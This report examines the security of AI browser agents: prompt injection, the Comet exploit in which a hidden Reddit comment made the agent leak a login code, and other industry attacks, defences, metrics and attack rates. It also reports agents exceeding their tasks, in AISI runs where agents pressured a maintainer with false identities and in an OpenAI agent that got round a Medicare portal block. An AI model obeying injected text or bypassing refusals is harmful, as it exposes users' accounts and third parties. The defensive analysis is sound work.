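# Safety conditions for AI agents that act across the web in a user's browser

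## How a browser agent works and how a web page can misdirect it

A browser agent is a language model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. The user types a request, such as booking a table or filling in a school form, and the agent opens pages, clicks, types and submits. It usually does this while the user is signed in to their accounts. A website recognises this signed-in state, called a session, by cookies, which are small pieces of data that the site gave the browser and that the browser sends back with each request. The browser sends the same cookies whether a person or a program clicks, so an agent inside the user's browser may be able to read the user's mail or order goods on a stored card without learning a password.

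A browser agent can make mistakes even without an attacker. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the help page for the agent in Chrome, lists purchases without the user's permission, wrong quantities in a shopping cart, and tasks that the agent wrongly confirms as done. The other danger is text that somebody has placed on a page to misdirect an agent, which can work because of how the agent runs.

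### The loop

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), a security study from Ben-Gurion University, describes a cycle common to browser agents. Software around the model collects the current page's content and sends it to the model with the user's task. The model replies with an instruction, such as to click the button marked "Continue". The browser carries out the instruction, the page changes, and the software collects and sends the new content.

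Suppose a user asks the agent to put the ingredients of a recipe into a supermarket basket. On the first pass, the model receives the request and the recipe page, and outputs a command to open the supermarket's site. On the second pass, it receives the request, a record of the first pass that includes the ingredients, and the supermarket's front page, and outputs a command to type "flour" into the search box. The passes continue, one action at a time, until the model reports that the task is finished or returns control to the user. In Chrome, the clicking and typing happen on the user's device while the model runs in Google's cloud, as 9to5Google reported in *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026).

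The model can receive a page as a picture or as text, and both have drawbacks. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) draws on a year of running a commercial agent. A screenshot shows the layout as a person would see it, but the model then has to hit small targets. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser at the time, sometimes needed several minutes of repeated attempts to choose a day in a date picker with 24-pixel cells. The page's raw code is precise but very long. One form field for a weight in kilograms took more than 100 lines. Browsers also keep a shorter description of each page for screen readers, called the accessibility tree, which represented the same field with two entries, each with a reference number. To fill in the field, the model outputs a command to type text into element 39. But many pages label their buttons badly, and the tree may not show which of two overlapping windows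 is on top, so Vardanyan's agent combines the tree with screenshots.

This choice affects both safety and accuracy because it determines which words reach the model. A text version of a page can contain words that the page's styling hides from a person. An agent that works from screenshots can still read words in an image or an advertisement.

Vardanyan explains that some agents keep every page and result in their history in full, while others compress them into a short record. In both cases, what the model read at an early step can affect what it does many steps later, on a different website.

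### What the browser keeps apart

Browsers have long had to run code from websites whose operators do not trust one another. They separate these sites by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. https://mail.example.com and https://shop.example.com have different origins because their host names differ, even if one company owns both.

The same-origin policy is a browser rule that stops a script on one origin from reading another origin's data. A script on a shop's page can make the browser send certain requests to a mail service, but the browser won't let the script read the reply unless the mail service allows it. Without this rule, a script on any page could read a mailbox open in another tab.

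Site isolation adds a second, lower-level barrier by running pages from different sites in separate processes. An attacker who takes over one page's process therefore finds no other site's data in its memory. A site is broader than an origin, and the two example addresses above belong to the same site, so the same-origin policy, rather than site isolation, separates them.

Both barriers restrict the code that a page brings with it, and the agent is not part of that code. It reads what the browser has already displayed for the user, and the page receives its clicks and keystrokes as the user's own. Once the text of an email has entered the agent's history, it is part of the model's input. If the model then outputs a command to type that text into a comment box on another site, the browser has nothing to block, because no page's code has read another site's data. A person who copies a paragraph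 from one tab into another does the same thing, and browser makers never meant the policy to prevent that, but the person knows what the paragraph is and why it is going there.

A vendor cannot simply extend the old rule to the agent, because much useful work involves carrying information from one site to another. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) gives the example of taking ingredients from one site and adding them to a shopping cart on another. Parker argues that if an attacker misdirects an agent that may visit any site, the agent becomes a way around site isolation, and that the effects are most severe in a local browser with many signed-in accounts. A remedy would have to allow the transfers a task needs and block the rest, which is harder than blocking them all.

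### Instructions and data in one stream

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in content the agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. It is called "indirect" because the user does not type the instruction. The user is the victim and has usually asked for something harmless. The attacker does not need to own the website. Parker names user reviews and frames embedded from other sites among the places where such text can appear, and it can also appear in an email or a shared document.

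A conventional program can keep commands and data apart. For example, when a web shop looks up a customer in a database, it can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database treats the name as data whatever characters it contains. A language model instead receives the developer's rules, the user's request, the history and the page as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text or image), and it computes its next output from the whole sequence.

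Developers can put markers around the page's text and train the model to give it less weight. Google uses a similar technique called "spotlighting", which directs the model to prefer the instructions of the user and the system over anything on the page. But the markers are part of the sequence the model reads, and its preference is learned rather than enforced by code. Even with this training, Parker calls the model that plans Chrome's actions "inherently vulnerable" to injection. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), which launched the company's own browser, also told users that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

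Better markers would not fully solve the problem, because web pages also contain many instructions that the agent ought to follow. For example, a form may require the date in a certain order, or a checkout page may require a postcode before it shows delivery times. An agent that ignored every instruction on a page could not finish the task, so it has to judge whether each one serves the user's request. The same model makes that judgement, using a stream of text that already includes the attacker's words.

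Chaikin and Kaul Sahib argue in *Agentic Browser Security* that once a model has received both a trusted request and untrusted page content, the browser must treat all of the model's output as potentially unsafe. On that view, better training is useful but cannot be the only protection for the user's accounts.

### The confused deputy

The agent is in the position of a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that uses one party's authority on a target that another party chose. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to the files in a certain directory, including a billing file. A user who lacked that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

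A browser agent acts with the authority of the user's session on a target that comes from the page. The page's author cannot open the user's mailbox, but the agent can, and it will do so on the author's behalf if it mistakes the page's text for part of its task. The mail service is unlikely to refuse the request, because it is valid and carries valid cookies.

Cross-site request forgery is an earlier version of this problem. In this attack, one site causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the visitor's cookies. Websites responded by putting a secret value in their own forms, so that a request composed elsewhere fails. This defence does not help against a misdirected agent, because the agent submits the site's real form, which contains the secret value.

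### The Comet disclosure of August 2025

Comet is a browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI search company Perplexity. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing an agent for it, found that an attacker could use text on a public page to take control of Comet's agent. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib published the finding with a demonstration on August 20, 2025.

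In the demonstration, a comment in a Reddit discussion contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader chooses to reveal it. A user opened the discussion and pressed Comet's button for a summary. Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's request, and the model followed the instructions in the comment. Without any further action from the user, the agent looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account and triggered a one-time login code for that account. It then opened the user's mailbox, which was already signed in, and read the code. It posted the address and the code as a public reply on Reddit, where the attacker could collect them and take over the account.

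No script read data across origins. The browser loaded each page as usual, with the user's own cookies, and the data passed from the mailbox to Reddit through the model's history. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib conclude that the same-origin policy is "effectively useless" against such an attack. That is a fair description of this path, though the policy still restricted scripts as usual. They also object that the agent could open mail and post replies while summarising a public discussion, a task that requires no account and no action on any other site. This objection seems at least as important. If Comet had given the model no tools when asked for a summary, the same hidden comment could have spoiled the summary and little else.

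Perplexity acknowledged the report on July 27, 2025, two days after Brave sent it, and made a first fix. Brave tested again the next day and found the fix incomplete. On August 13 the vulnerability appeared to be fixed, and Brave disclosed it publicly a week later. Brave then added an update saying that further tests had shown Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that it had reported the problem again. The dates and the assessment of the fixes come from Brave, which competes with Perplexity. Still, the sequence is consistent with the cause described above, since a developer can block a particular attack quickly while the model still has difficulty telling a user's request from the content of a page.

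Kaul Sahib later wrote, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, that several disclosures after the one about Comet had shown a weakness across the industry. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a year after the Comet disclosure, the security firm Zenity presented attacks on five products, including Chrome with Gemini, Edge with Copilot and Anthropic's Claude extension. According to SC Media, injected text led the Claude extension to send phishing emails and Gemini to delete servers in a cloud account. Google patched every flaw Zenity reported to it. The other makers said they could not reproduce some flaws, already knew of them or did not think them worth fixing.

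### The products in December 2026

What a misdirected agent can reach depends a good deal on where it runs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents that run as browser extensions, agents that start a fresh browser on the user's machine with none of the user's logins, and agents that run in a remote browser. Their list omits browsers with a built-in agent, which are like extensions in that the agent works within the user's logged-in sessions.

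The maker of a full browser also controls the browser's own code, so Google, for instance, can have Chrome withhold parts of a page from the model. An extension, which is an add-on to someone else's browser, can do only what that browser permits, and it runs alongside other extensions, which can interfere with it. The AI Central newsletter article *Open Sesame!* recounts how the security firm LayerX showed in May 2026 that a second extension with no declared permissions could steer Claude in Chrome into sharing a private file. Anthropic released a patch, and LayerX got around it within three hours.

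A remote browser runs on a server, apart from the user's computer and stored passwords. Injected text can still misdirect the agent there, but the agent starts without access to the user's logged-in accounts. This protection weakens once the user signs in to a site in the remote browser, and some services keep those logins between tasks. OpenAI added a cloud browser to ChatGPT's Work mode in July 2026, according to Android Authority. Microsoft offers a similar tool to developers who build their own agents. *Browser automation tool in Microsoft Foundry is now GA* (Muralidharan, 2026) describes it as a set of managed browsers with a live view and human control.

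Most of the products that consumers and office workers meet are full browsers or extensions:

- **Gemini in Chrome** is part of a full browser. Google launched its agent, auto browse, in January 2026 for subscribers to its dearer AI plans. It reached those subscribers on Android phones in the United States by August, as Dsilva (2026), in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*, announced. On December 3 Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India, according to McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*. Google describes the agent as experimental and holds the user responsible for what it does, unexpected purchases included.

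- **Copilot in Edge** is also part of a full browser. Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) introduced agentic browsing as a limited preview in May. Microsoft announced general availability for business customers on November 17, as Mynavi News reported in *Microsoft EdgeにAIエージェントの新機能、複数サイトにまたがる作業を自動化* (2026). The agent works in a hidden Edge tab with the user's own sign-ins, and it is off until an administrator enables it, according to an August test by Nopanen (2026), in *Copilot Cowork browser use*.

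- **Comet** is a full browser on Chromium, the open-source code that also underlies Chrome and Edge. Perplexity still offers it, but since September 2026 control of the browser has required paid credits, as Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, reported. In late November users sued the company. They allege, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, that Comet went on collecting the addresses of pages they visited after they had switched the collection off.

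- **Claude in Chrome** is an extension. Anthropic made it generally available on all paid plans on August 26, 2026, according to @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？*, a Japanese trade report. It uses the logins already present in the browser and runs only in Chrome on a desktop computer.

These products differ in which actions they leave to the user and which sites they may visit, but each normally acts with the user's own logins.

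OpenAI has retired ChatGPT Atlas, which it launched on October 21, 2025, as a full browser for Mac computers. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave July 9, 2026, as the planned date for announcing the withdrawal and August 9 as the day the browser would stop working. A later help page, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, lists it as retired, with no further updates. SC Media wrongly put its lifetime at 20 months; by OpenAI's dates, it was less than ten.

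OpenAI no longer offers its own browser, but its agent now works in other companies' browsers. In October 2026 the company upgraded its ChatGPT extension for Chrome, Edge, Brave and Opera so that it can send messages and fill in forms in the user's tabs, as Engadget reported in *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs to do tasks*. With the right permissions, it can act on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail and Salesforce, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*.

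## What would count as safe, and how it is measured

A browser agent can cause harm in four ways. A hostile page may manipulate it, it may make a mistake on a harmless page, it may go past the limits of its task in order to finish it, or the user may ask for something harmful. A safeguard can work well against one of these and do nothing about another. For example, a filter that detects injected text won't stop the agent from booking the wrong week.

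### Four sources of harm

A hostile page can attack an agent with injected instructions, or it can deceive the agent as it would a person, with a false prompt or a box that is already ticked. *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of how web agents withstand attack, treats these as separate methods with the same three goals: getting the agent to enter private information such as a card number, download a suspicious file, or grant a permission such as camera access.

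*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* (2026) covers a wider range of attacks. Its taxonomy lists 20, drawn from both the older web and work on language models, and the researchers built 18 of them. They found that ten established web threats can return, often in a stronger form, once page content can influence an agent. They repeated 14 attacks on four models from several vendors and got similar results, so the weakness does not seem specific to one company's model.

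Earlier security work on these browsers covered more than injection, contrary to the paper's claim. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested agents on dark patterns, which are page designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. It ran every agent three times on each of 88 scenarios, all with a single dark pattern. Agents fell for designs that obstruct the user in 52.2% of cases and for designs that rely on social engineering in 47.9%.

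In the same study, the three best agents completed between 72.0% and 76.3% of their tasks when no dark pattern was present, so about one task in four failed even though nobody was trying to mislead the agent. Many such failures probably only waste time, but some cost money. The advisory firm Gartner lists expensive but incorrect company purchases among the risks of these browsers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*.

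Gartner's list also includes an example of misuse by the user, in which employees tell the agent to complete their cybersecurity training. A confirmation, where the agent pauses for the user to approve an action, doesn't prevent this because the user will approve it. The model has to refuse, or the employer or website has to detect the misuse.

### Agents that exceeded their task

Two cases from the summer of 2026 show agents going beyond their task with no attacker involved.

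The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs measuring how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. In ten of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

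Mythos 5 exceeded its task in nine of the 43 runs it took part in (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3%). These rates should be read with caution because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts and files left by an earlier agent.

The test conditions also made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests of this kind. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real, so it is unclear how many of the 19 actions they took knowingly. OpenAI adds that AISI counted the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions because the task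 did not require them and they involved real accounts and services outside the test.

The other case began with a more ordinary request, for figures on Australian public spending on medicines. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for these figures when the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the restriction and reached non-public files, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

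OpenAI was running an internal evaluation at the time of the breach and noticed the activity only in August, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox for disclosures. The government's systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will examine why.

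AISI gave its agents a hacking task with safeguards turned off, in configurations that the public cannot buy, and OpenAI was testing its agent internally. Neither setting was a consumer browser, so the cases don't show how often an agent would overstep while shopping or booking a trip. But a browser user could easily have typed the Medicare request, and websites often refuse requests, for example when a fare has sold out or a page is open only to members. An agent in the user's browser would meet such refusals while logged in to the user's accounts.

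### Three standards of safety

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and two nights in Lisbon for no more than €600. The browser is signed in to the user's email and bank. Whether this is safe depends on the standard of safety used.

One standard is that the agent should do no worse than a careful human user. OpenAI states a similar goal in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which is that people can trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Researchers can test this standard by showing people and agents the same pages. Matching ordinary users would not be a very demanding standard. *DECEPTICON* (2025) built a test set of 700 dark patterns and found that 31% of its human users fell for them.

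The travel agent might meet this standard for most of the booking, by declining unwanted insurance and choosing the right dates as reliably as a careful traveller. It could still follow hidden text that no traveller would see. Researchers at the University of Washington found that agents were vulnerable to attacks that would not fool human users. A successful attack could also affect more people, since everyone who uses the same browser may depend on the same model, whereas a trick that catches one traveller may fail on the next.

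A different kind of standard, a bounded maximum loss, limits the damage whatever the model does. If the agent could pay only with a virtual card limited to €600 and could not open the bank's site, the most it could spend would be €600. The arrangement described above has no such limit, because the agent can open both the bank's site and the mailbox, which receives login codes from other services, as the attack on Comet showed. The vendor would therefore have to limit spending, which messages the agent can read, and where it can send their contents. Even then, the standard would not limit how often things go wrong, so an agent that wasted the full €600 on every trip would satisfy it.

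The strictest standard is a guarantee under stated assumptions. It requires a deterministic safeguard, a rule enforced by code outside the model that holds whatever the model outputs. For the travel agent, the guarantee might be that text on a travel site can never cause a bank transfer. This might depend on the browser's code having no relevant flaw, and on every transfer needing the user's approval on a screen the agent cannot operate. The guarantee fails if the user approves a transfer without reading the request. It also covers only transfers, so a hotel's page could still lead the agent to book a worse room, because the user asked it to book a room.

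Comparing the agent with a careful person works for choosing the flight and hotel, where errors are fairly common and the possible loss is limited. Access to the bank and the mailbox needs a bound or a guarantee instead, because one error there could cost far more than the trip.

### What the rates measure

Tests of browser agents usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. An agent that does nothing scores zero, and some real agents come close to doing nothing. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* reviews recordings of 50 runs in which an agent avoided the dark pattern but failed the task. In some of them, the agent had stalled or become stuck in a loop.

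The rate also depends on what the testers count as an attack and as a success. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier tests for using unrealistic scenarios, giving the attacker too much power, and looking at steps in isolation. If an agent begins to obey an injected instruction and opens the mailbox, but then fails to find the message the attacker wants, the attack succeeds under a test of single steps but fails under a test of the final outcome.

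The task completion rate is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes with a given safeguard in place. An agent that does nothing scores zero, but an attack that leaves the user's task intact may not lower the rate. The user may miss such an attack too, since a traveller who receives the correct booking has little reason to check whether the agent also sent an email. *WebTrap* (2026) describes attacks designed to look like one more step in the user's own task. It reports that these attacks achieved the attacker's goal and completed the user's task in the same run far more often than the earlier attacks used for comparison.

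Approvals per task, the number of times the agent stops to ask the user for approval, measures the burden on them but is hard to interpret without the other figures. A low number may mean that the safeguards are precise or that the agent spends money without asking. A high number may suggest that the agent is cautious, but a user who has approved ten harmless steps may not read the eleventh request.

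Reporting whether the agent avoided harm together with whether it finished the task is more informative than reporting either alone. The dark-pattern study sorts runs into four groups by whether the agent fell for the trap and whether it finished the task. The user wants only one of these results, a finished task with the trap avoided. The share of runs that end this way, reported with the number of approvals, is harder to improve by making the agent idle or reckless. But this measure still treats all harm as equal, so a leaked seat preference and an emptied account each count as one failure.

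### How strong an attacker to assume

Every attack success rate also depends on what the attacker is assumed to control and know. Shapira and colleagues argue that attacks that require access to the agent itself are unrealistic in most cases, and they study attackers who can only change web content. In *DoomArena* (2025), the attacker buys advertising space on copies of a discussion site and a shop, and puts text there that the agent can read but a person can't see. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) assumes an attacker who can write on one page that the agent will read, such as a review or a shared document, but does not control the service the agent is signed in to. This attacker knows the model, the software around it and the defence.

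In fixed-attack testing, testers write one list of attacks and use it on every agent. This takes few resources and makes products easy to compare. But a developer can train a model on the list, and a real attacker can reword an attack that fails.

An adaptive attack is adjusted to the particular defence it faces. OpenAI built an automated attacker to make such attacks, using a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The attacker sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which returns the agent's likely reasoning and actions, and then revises its attempt. It can see reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders. In one result, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. The attacker also found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not. *MUZZLE*, by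 Syros, Rose and colleagues, describes another adaptive system for testing web agents, developed at Northeastern University and Mozilla.

Adaptive tests are more informative than fixed ones, but a result of zero successful attacks only means that this attacker found nothing with the time and computing power it had. A worst-case analysis avoids this uncertainty by assuming that the attacker chooses the model's output once the model has read untrusted content. The tester then works out what the surrounding code would still allow, without counting model training or attack detection as protection. This assumption is too pessimistic for predicting what will usually happen, but it is the right one for checking a maximum loss. In the travel example, if the agent can send money from the bank without approval, the tester assumes the attacker can too.

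### Repeated exposure

A low attack success rate can still mean a high risk over time. If each hostile page has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. In general, for a success rate *p* and *n* hostile pages, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

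| Success rate per hostile page | 10 hostile pages | 100 hostile pages | 1,000 hostile pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the attack success rate falls tenfold, a user can meet about ten times as many hostile pages at the same risk. If one page in 10,000 were hostile, a user would open about a million pages before meeting 100 hostile ones. But a vendor has to consider all its users together. If a million users each met one hostile page, a success rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 successful attacks.

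Attempts on the web are often not independent. Suppose the average is 1% because one attack in a hundred always works and the others never do. A user who meets the same attack on 100 pages has a 1% chance of harm, not the 63% that independent attempts would give. But attackers can find the attack that works and copy it, and it will succeed against every user of that model. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so the hundredth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first.

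At a 1% attack success rate, 100 hostile pages produce one success on average, whether or not the successes are independent. Independence does affect how much time a vendor has to react. If successes are scattered, the vendor may be able to study an early one and fix the flaw before many users are harmed, but an attack that works on everybody may do much of its damage before the fix arrives.

### Whether broad access should wait

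These points lead to an argument that browser agents should not have broad access until deterministic safeguards exist:

1. A language model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data.
2. Training and detection are therefore probabilistic safeguards: they lower the chance of a successful injection without excluding it.
3. In a signed-in browser, one success can cause a severe loss.
4. Over enough pages and users, some attacks will succeed.
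5. Rules enforced outside the model can exclude the worst losses.
6. A vendor should not expose users to severe losses that it could exclude.

There is little dispute that language models are vulnerable to prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's data as a command. He warns that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because a language model cannot separate data from commands as a database can, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Pupneja, in *Separating Control and Data Planes for Safe Agentic Browsing*, also regards the weakness as an architectural flaw. OpenAI wrote on December 22, 2025, that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

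OpenAI also accepts that the losses could be severe. For example, it says an attack could hypothetically send money, forward a sensitive email or delete files in the cloud. The frequency of successful attacks is less certain because it depends on how many hostile pages users encounter and how hard attackers try.

Sources disagree mainly about what rules outside the model can achieve. OpenAI says that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". That is true of a guarantee that the model will never follow injected text, but a rule that keeps the agent off a bank's site does not depend on whether the model follows such text. David C recommends safeguards like this, which limit what the system can do even when an attacker has confused the model.

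Such rules make the agent less useful. David C cites a simple principle from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. If the travel agent followed this strictly, then after reading a hotel's page it could do only what the hotel itself is allowed to do. That would prevent it from stealing from the user's bank, but also from paying for the room. A workable browser needs rules that still let the agent complete its task, and these are harder to write.

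OpenAI responds to the risk with several layers of defence and quick patches. When its automated attacker finds a new kind of attack, the company trains an updated model against it and uses the record of the attack to improve monitoring and other safeguards. It had just shipped one such update to all Atlas users. OpenAI expects this cycle to keep reducing the risk and to make attacks more expensive. That is plausible, and finding attacks before criminals do is useful, but the post gives no attack success rate from before or after the update and does not say what level of remaining risk would be acceptable. OpenAI also advises users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmations carefully and give narrow instructions. Staying logged out limits what an attacker can reach, but it depends on the user remembering to do it.

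In the NCSC post, David C writes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model, though he does not call for a ban. He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Websites widely adopted databases before most had dealt with the flaw, and a decade of breaches followed before defaults improved.

Gartner went further in December 2025, when its analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts told heads of corporate security that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*). They objected that the default settings favour user experience over security. They were also concerned about the agent's own errors and misuse by employees, so better protection against injection would not resolve all their objections. An opinion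 article, Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025), calls the ban futile because these browsers are already in use throughout companies. The ban may be unenforceable, but that does not make the browsers safer.

The case for waiting is strong where the agent can reach a bank account or a mailbox, but much weaker where it reads public pages while logged out, since an attacker has far less to gain. Prompt injection is only one reason to wait. AISI concluded from its own incident that good containment should not rely on the model to stay within its limits. A €600 card limit still applies if a page has deceived the agent, if the agent has misread a price, or if it has looked for a way around a refusal.

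## Training models to resist injected instructions, and detecting attacks

Most vendors' first defence against injected instructions is to train the model to ignore them and run a second program to detect them. Neither safeguard stops every attack, so their value depends on how often they fail and whether that rate rises when attackers change their methods.

### Ranking instructions by their source

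A developer can train a model to give some sources of instructions priority over others. The developer's rules usually come first, then the user's request, then any text from a web page or email. The model trains on examples in which these sources conflict. For instance, a user asks for a summary of a product's reviews, and one review contains an instruction to open the user's account settings. Training rewards the model for writing the summary and leaving the settings alone. Training also needs examples of page instructions that the agent should follow, such as the date format required on a form.

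OpenAI tests indirect injections separately from direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. One likely reason for the gap is that a page's text can look like an ordinary step in the task.

To apply the ranking, the model needs information about where each piece of text came from. When an agent opens a page, the software around the model labels the content as the result of a tool call, which is a command the model issues to read or do something. If the user copies text from the page and pastes it into the agent's side panel, the text loses that label because it arrives as part of the user's message.

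This gap has recently widened in one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text the user pastes. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) found no figure for the size of this regression. The regression could particularly affect careful users, such as someone who pastes a suspicious email into the panel to ask whether it is genuine.

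### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Google uses in Chrome, helps the model tell where text came from. In its simplest form, the developer puts markers before and after the page's content. An attacker who knows the markers could write a false closing marker into the page, so the developer may generate new ones for each request. A stronger form inserts a special character between all the words of the page, which marks the text throughout and not only at its edges. The developer can also encode the whole text, but the model then has to decode it, and weaker models make mistakes.

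This safeguard is easy to add because it doesn't require retraining the model. Microsoft combines it with its Prompt Shields detector, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. But a model can still follow an injected instruction even when it recognises the instruction as page text.

### Training on known attacks

Developers also collect attacks that have worked and train the next model to resist them. Google has trained Gemini on known attacks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a growing library of attacks drawn from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library, which it uses in training future models and the detectors that run beside them.

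A library of past attacks is always somewhat out of date, so developers use automated attackers, such as the one OpenAI built for Atlas, to look for new attacks. OpenAI now uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with one another. The company trains its models against GPT-Red's attacks and checks that they can still complete legitimate tasks.

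### Scanning each page

A page classifier is a separate model that estimates whether the content an agent is about to read contains an attack. Chrome's classifier checks every page the agent sees. It runs alongside the model that plans the agent's actions, which saves time, and it blocks any action based on content it judges to be a deliberate attempt to misdirect the agent. Parker says the classifier "cannot flag everything" that might maliciously influence the model, and presents it as one of several layers of defense.

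Anthropic uses detectors, which it calls probes, to scan the results of tool calls. When a probe detects a likely attack, the software warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user before acting. A mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken block, but warnings leave the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to influence.

Perplexity released its own detector, BrowseSafe, in late 2025, along with a public benchmark of web pages with and without injected instructions. The pages contain the clutter of real sites, and the attacks are designed to make the model take actions rather than print a particular phrase. Perplexity reported an F1 score of about 0.90 for the detector. This score combines precision, the share of flagged pages that are hostile, with recall, the share of hostile pages that the detector flags. At that score, the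 detector misses about 10% of the attacks in the test if precision and recall are equal, and at most about 18%, which happens if it never raises a false alarm. Perplexity also found that detectors did better on attacks hidden in a page's code than on those written into visible parts such as footers and table cells. This is a problem for browser agents because reviews and comments are visible text.

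False alarms are a bigger problem on the open web than in a benchmark, because hostile pages are much rarer there. Suppose one page in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Over a million pages, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks but also flag 9,999 harmless pages, or about 110 for every attack it caught. A vendor that blocked the agent at every alarm would soon annoy its users, so it has a reason to make the detector less sensitive, which lets more attacks through.

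### The attack success rates that developers publish

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures for browser agents, and they have changed considerably in a year. In November 2025, it tested its models against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 8.0% of the attacks it encountered when it had no other protection, and on 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. These are shares of individual attacks, so they don't show how many environments the attacker eventually succeeded in.

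Later models stopped every attack in an early version of this testing, even without probes or other classifiers, so Anthropic replaced it with a test that uses stronger attacks from professional testers. On the new test, attacks that reached the model succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5 without additional safeguards. None succeeded once Anthropic switched on its probes and a second classifier, which compares each proposed action with the user's request. With the same protection, the rate for Claude Fable 5 was 0.3%, and Anthropic says all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic does not give the number of attempts or say whether the testers could adjust their attacks to each model.

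Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that Opus 5.5 is more resistant to injection than Opus 5 and matches or beats it in web browsing. The percentages for Opus 5 are therefore the best available guide to how Opus 5.5 performs in a browser. In October 2026 Anthropic also released Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Haiku 5.5 is much better at ignoring such commands.

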